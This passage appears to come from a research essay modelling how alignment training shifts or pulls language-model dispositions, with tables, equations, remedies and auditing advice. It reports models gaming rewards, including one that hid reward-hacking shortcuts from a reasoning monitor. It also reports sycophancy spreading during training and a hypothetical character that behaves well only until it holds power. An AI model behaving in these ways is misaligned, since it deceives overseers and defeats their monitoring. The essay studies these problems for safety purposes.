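| 95% chat, 5% agentic | 5.8% | 8.8% | 0.16 |
| Half chat, half agentic | 12.5% | 42.5% | 0.59 |
| Agentic only | 20% | 80% | 1 |

Model B would still show the trait four times as often as Model A in agentic tasks, but a developer whose test was 95% chat would conclude that training had removed most of the difference between the models.

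Averaging over a conversation can hide a similar problem. If the rate of an unwanted trait rises steadily from 1% in the first turn to 19% in the fifteenth, the average is 10%, the same as for a model that stays at 10% throughout. Testing only the first turn would show the trait a tenth as often in the model with the rising rate, although by the fifteenth turn that model shows it almost twice as often.

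## What each picture implies for residual misalignment

Residual misalignment is the unwanted behaviour that remains after alignment training. If fine-tuning shifts a model's dispositions by a fixed amount, the model keeps its original faults unless the shift happens to cancel them. If fine-tuning pulls dispositions toward a target, the original faults fade, but the model takes on any faults in the target. Which of these leaves fewer prompts that trigger dangerous behaviour depends largely on how many prompts the training affects.

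### Where the remaining error comes from

Let x* be the intended disposition, in log-odds. Under displacement, the error after training is

x' − x* = (x − x*) + d.

The term x − x* is the inherited fault, and the shift d removes it only if the two are equal and opposite. A smaller shift leaves part of the fault, and a larger one overshoots. Overshooting is harmless when the trait is purely bad, but it does harm when a disposition has a right level, as many do. For example, a model that never asks clarifying questions guesses too much, and one that always asks is tiresome to use.

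Under attraction, the error is

x' − x* = (1 − k)(x − x*) + k(T − x*).

Here the inherited fault shrinks to a fraction 1 − k of its original size, and what remains is due to unfinished training. The other term comes from a wrong target, and it grows as training continues. The table shows the effect of repeated training on Models A and B, with d = −2, k = 0.75 and T = −3 as before. Suppose the developer wants a rate of 1%.

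| Rounds | A, displacement | B, displacement | A, attraction | B, attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 35% | 7% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

Under displacement, three rounds are right for Model B and too many for Model A, so the developer has to choose the amount of training separately for each model. Under attraction, the same amount suits both, but neither model will get below 4.7%, the rate at the target. A model that starts better than the target gets worse, as the most aligned model in Tice and colleagues' experiment did.

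A developer who sees improvement level off should therefore suspect the data or the grader. But reward training also slows down when the bad behaviour rarely appears in the samples, so a plateau doesn't prove that the target is wrong.

### How much depends on coverage

These equations describe one disposition at a time, but a model's tendency to misbehave varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose that before alignment training, the log-odds of misbehaviour are normally distributed across prompts, with mean −3 and standard deviation 2. The model is then more likely than not to misbehave on 6.7% of prompts.

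A uniform shift of −3 moves the mean to −6 and leaves the standard deviation at 2. Even odds are then three standard deviations above the mean, and 0.13% of prompts exceed them. Attraction with k = 0.75 toward −6 moves the mean only to −5.25, but it cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, which puts even odds more than ten standard deviations above the mean. If attraction has no effect on a random 5% of prompts, those prompts keep their original 6.7% chance of exceeding even odds, so 0.33% of all prompts still exceed them.

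| Training | Prompts above even odds | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 13% |
| Uniform shift of −3 | 0.13% | 1.4% |
| Attraction on every prompt | almost none | 0.6% |
| Attraction on 95% of prompts | 0.33% | 1.2% |

The last case, attraction with a gap, has a slightly better average than the uniform shift but two and a half times as many dangerous prompts. Attraction loses its advantage in dangerous prompts once it misses about 2% of them, and its advantage in the average once it misses about 7%.

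Displacement's advantage in this example comes from assuming that the shift reaches every prompt. If the shift also missed 5% of prompts, 0.46% would remain above even odds, and attraction would be better by both measures. A vector added to every activation reaches every prompt, but training on examples may not.

The missed prompts are also unlikely to be a random sample. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose model had become broadly misaligned under realistic conditions. Standard alignment training made it behave safely on chat-like prompts, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks. If the missed 5% are tasks where the model starts with, on average, a 50% chance of behaving dangerously, the total is 2.5% instead of 0.33%.

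### When the grading sets the wrong target

Coverage only helps if the target is right, and a grader can set the wrong target by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

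During this run, words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

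Taking a shortcut and mentioning it are separate dispositions. The penalty pushed the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, which it could do without taking fewer of them. The figures come from a single starting model, so they fit either picture, but more of the same training would probably have widened the gap between what the grader saw and what the model did. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

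A grader that checks exactly the right thing can still produce an unwanted trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Prompts included a hint from the user, which was correct 10% to 90% of the time depending on the run. When at least half of the hints were correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. When 25% or fewer were correct, or training included no hints, it ended up ignoring the wrong hints. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so when hints were right more often than that, following them was probably an easier way for this model to earn reward than doing the sum.

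They explain the result with an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. (A further term applies to traits measured inside the model, where the score of a given response can itself change.) A trait spreads if the responses that show it tend to become more probable, whatever the reason. The researchers call this hitchhiking. A trait that no response shows can't spread at all.

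For a trait that is either present or absent, at rate p, the equation becomes

Δp = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀),

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for responses with and without the trait. The log-odds then shift by ln(ω₁/ω₀). This is true of any update by definition, so it is not evidence for displacement. Displacement makes the further claim that ω₁/ω₀ is the same for every starting model, and in the arithmetic task it probably wouldn't be. A model that could already do the sums would have much less to gain from the hints.

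### Remedies

The example with many prompts shows how differently some remedies work. The table gives the share of prompts above even odds.

| Change | Uniform shift | Attraction missing 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 0.33% |
| Repeat the same training | 0.0003% | 0.33% |
| Lower every starting log-odds by 1 | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| Move the target from −6 to −7 | no target | 0.33% |
| Reach half of the missed prompts | none missed | 0.17% |

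**Changing pretraining.** If pretraining improves the starting disposition by one unit, the final disposition improves by one unit under displacement, but by only 1 − k units where attraction applies. The whole improvement remains on prompts that training misses, so changing pretraining still helps in the last column. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, about half of the differences created in pretraining survived.

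Pretraining may also determine which targets are available. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained toward a desired character from the first token of pretraining. They followed their written principles more faithfully than comparison models, resisted jailbreaks better and extended their values to moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. The paper concludes that later training controls which character the assistant becomes but can't install values the model never learned in pretraining. If so, pretraining matters a lot under attraction too, because it limits how close T can be to x*. Many of the gains disappeared after continued training or after abliteration, which removes a model's ability to refuse, although some advantage in values remained. The experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

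Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated emergent misalignment by using pretraining-style documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour in general. The model could then learn to reward hack without also moving toward a malicious character.

**Subtracting a direction.** If training adds the same unwanted shift to every model, a developer can measure the shift once and subtract it. If training instead pulls models toward a target, subtraction also works at first, but further training of the same kind undoes it. With k = 0.75, only a quarter of the correction remains after one more round and a sixteenth after two. The developer should therefore subtract after all other training, or change the data as well. The experiments on steering away from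 a trait showed that subtracting a vector during training can backfire.

Under attraction, the natural remedy is to correct and broaden the data, which determine both the target and the range of situations covered. Developers can't include every situation, so it matters how far a good disposition spreads. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on just two categories of safety data, harassment and illegal activity. The model became safer in general, including in categories they had filtered out of the training data. They propose judging alignment methods partly by projectability, meaning how far a method's effects extend beyond the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues' reinforcement learning on beneficial traits had similarly broad effects.

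It is hard to rely on good behaviour spreading to other subjects when examples of it are scarce. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to protect a model's alignment while training it on something risky. One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of good behaviour available to help confine the bad advice to medicine. Simply mixing in these examples slightly reduced alignment on other subjects. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

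In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. Users in the training data sometimes proposed an answer for the model to confirm, and the answer was always correct. After training, the model also began to confirm users' wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. On divisor problems, only examples of the assistant correcting someone about divisors protected against this, while corrections about a capital city did not.

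In both experiments, a KL penalty on the protective examples was among the more promising methods. At a given level of task performance, it preserved alignment better than mixing those examples into the training data. In the medical experiment, DPO did about as well. In the mathematics experiment, changing the weights only in directions that left the protective examples unaffected looked best, but the results varied widely between the six training seeds.

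A KL penalty preserves good and bad traits alike. Suppose an aligned model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and flatters users 40% of the time, and new data would pull both rates toward 10%. Suppose also that the penalty lowers k from 0.75 to 0.25.

| Trait | Before | After, without penalty | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Flattery | 40% | 15% | 30% |

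The penalty helps when the starting model is closer to what the developer wants than the target is, and hurts when the target is closer. It is therefore better suited to fine-tuning a model that is already well aligned than to the original alignment training. Azarbal and colleagues avoided part of the problem by applying the penalty only on examples of good behaviour. Developers can likewise preserve a model's good behaviour and let the rest change, but only if they know where its faults are.

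**Penalising the trait.** Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for any unwanted trait that training is found to amplify:

r_new = r_task − λs,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This changes the shift under displacement and the target under attraction, so it could work in either case. But the outcome depends on how well s measures the trait. Google's accident shows what can happen when a penalty applies to the visible signs of a behaviour.

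### What an auditor should measure

If fine-tuning shifts dispositions by a fixed amount d, the starting model provides the most useful evidence of where the final model will still misbehave. An auditor can measure the starting model's disposition on many kinds of prompt, estimate d from a few of them, and predict how the final model will behave on the rest. The prompts that produced the worst behavior before training should also produce the worst behavior afterwards. Auditors could therefore find remaining misbehavior more easily if companies gave them the starting model as well as the finished one.

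If fine-tuning pulls dispositions toward a target, the starting model is a weaker guide to behaviour on the prompts that training reached. The auditor should examine what set the target by reading the training data and grading rules and looking for responses that score well but shouldn't. The auditor can also continue the same training briefly. If misbehaviour barely changes, the model may already be at its target, in which case more of the same training won't fix it.

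Coverage determines how large a test has to be. If 0.33% of prompts are dangerous, an auditor needs about 900 randomly chosen prompts for a 95% chance of including one of them. If the auditor knows which kinds of prompt the training missed, about 45 prompts of those kinds would be enough. A test drawn from the same source as the training data would find almost nothing, however large it was. Each prompt also needs several sampled answers, since a single harmless answer doesn't show that a harmful one is unlikely.

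Auditors can also measure the pressures on a trait during training. Soubki and colleagues did this by sampling responses from one saved version of a model and calculating how much more or less probable the next version made them. In the arithmetic experiments, adding up these estimates gave the final level of sycophancy with an average error of 0.033. They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to solve word problems. Their estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes from one step to the next.

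Most of the movement in these features happened within about five steps, while accuracy continued to improve. An audit of the final model would have measured the total change but not its timing, so the researchers recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training. The method accounts for changes that have already occurred but doesn't forecast later ones. For internal features, the researchers also froze the layers they measured, which would often be impractical in real training. Without freezing, the direction that represents a trait may itself move.

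Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method, trait selection decomposition, which measures how much each training pressure contributes to a trait becoming more common. This would help an auditor choose a remedy. Two models could become deceptive at the same rate, one because the grader rewards deception and the other because deception tends to accompany correct answers. Correcting the grader would address the deception only in the first model.

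### Whether a good character is enough

Several of these remedies are meant to give the model a good character that will lead it to behave well in situations that training didn't cover. Researchers disagree about whether this approach could keep far more capable systems safe.

Part of the disagreement is about what drives a model's behaviour. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* describes two extremes. In the "shoggoth" view, the model has aims of its own and wears its character as a mask, so aligning the character is not enough. In the "operating system" view, the model runs the character as a computer runs a program, and all its decisions come from that character. The post places current models somewhere between the two. Marks and colleagues are confident that character explains an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less sure that it explains everything, or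 that it will explain as much once developers use longer and more intensive post-training.

The best argument for relying on character is that it addresses the coverage problem. Highly capable systems will face situations that no dataset contains, so a list of correct responses can't be complete. A disposition can fill the gaps if it spreads from a few examples to many new situations, and Del Pinal et al. and Jagadeesh et al. show that good dispositions sometimes do. The character needn't come from a superhuman example, because people of very different abilities can be honest or compassionate. Developers can also alternate between training on difficult tasks and training on character, so that neither overwrites the other.

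A more modest version of the argument requires character-based methods to work only for systems about as capable as human researchers. Those systems could then help find better methods for their successors, so the character would have to hold only until something else could replace it.

The best objection is that pretraining may not supply a target for superintelligent systems. It teaches a model to imitate characters in human writing, and none of that writing came from a superintelligent system. Even fiction about benevolent machines contains only what people could imagine. Reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning beyond human ability has to build mechanisms that imitation didn't supply, and nothing guarantees that the character will govern them. The model would also have to apply human values to choices no human has faced, and it might extend those values very differently from how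 people would on reflection.

In the error equation, T − x* could be small on every prompt that anyone can test and large on the ones that matter most. Some of those prompts would give the system real power, and a failure there might be impossible to correct. For example, a character that behaves well only while it lacks power would pass every test run before it gains power.

There is already some reason to worry about heavier training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* notes that some laboratories use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and cites evidence that reinforcement learning can erode alignment. This could happen through hitchhiking, in which even a correct reward for solving problems can strengthen an unwanted trait that helps solve them.

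The experiments on good character support its use in current models, but they provide little evidence about systems whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning. The opposing argument also lacks direct evidence so far, because it concerns systems that researchers can't study. One can accept both the experimental results and the opposing argument. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

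Researchers could already test part of this dispute by giving two copies of a model different characters, training both on the same difficult tasks with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and measuring the retention slope at each stage. A slope that fell toward 0 would mean training on tasks was replacing the characters with something common to both. A slope that stayed near 1 would be encouraging only if the average disposition also stayed the same, because both models could become steadily less honest without the difference between their characters shrinking.
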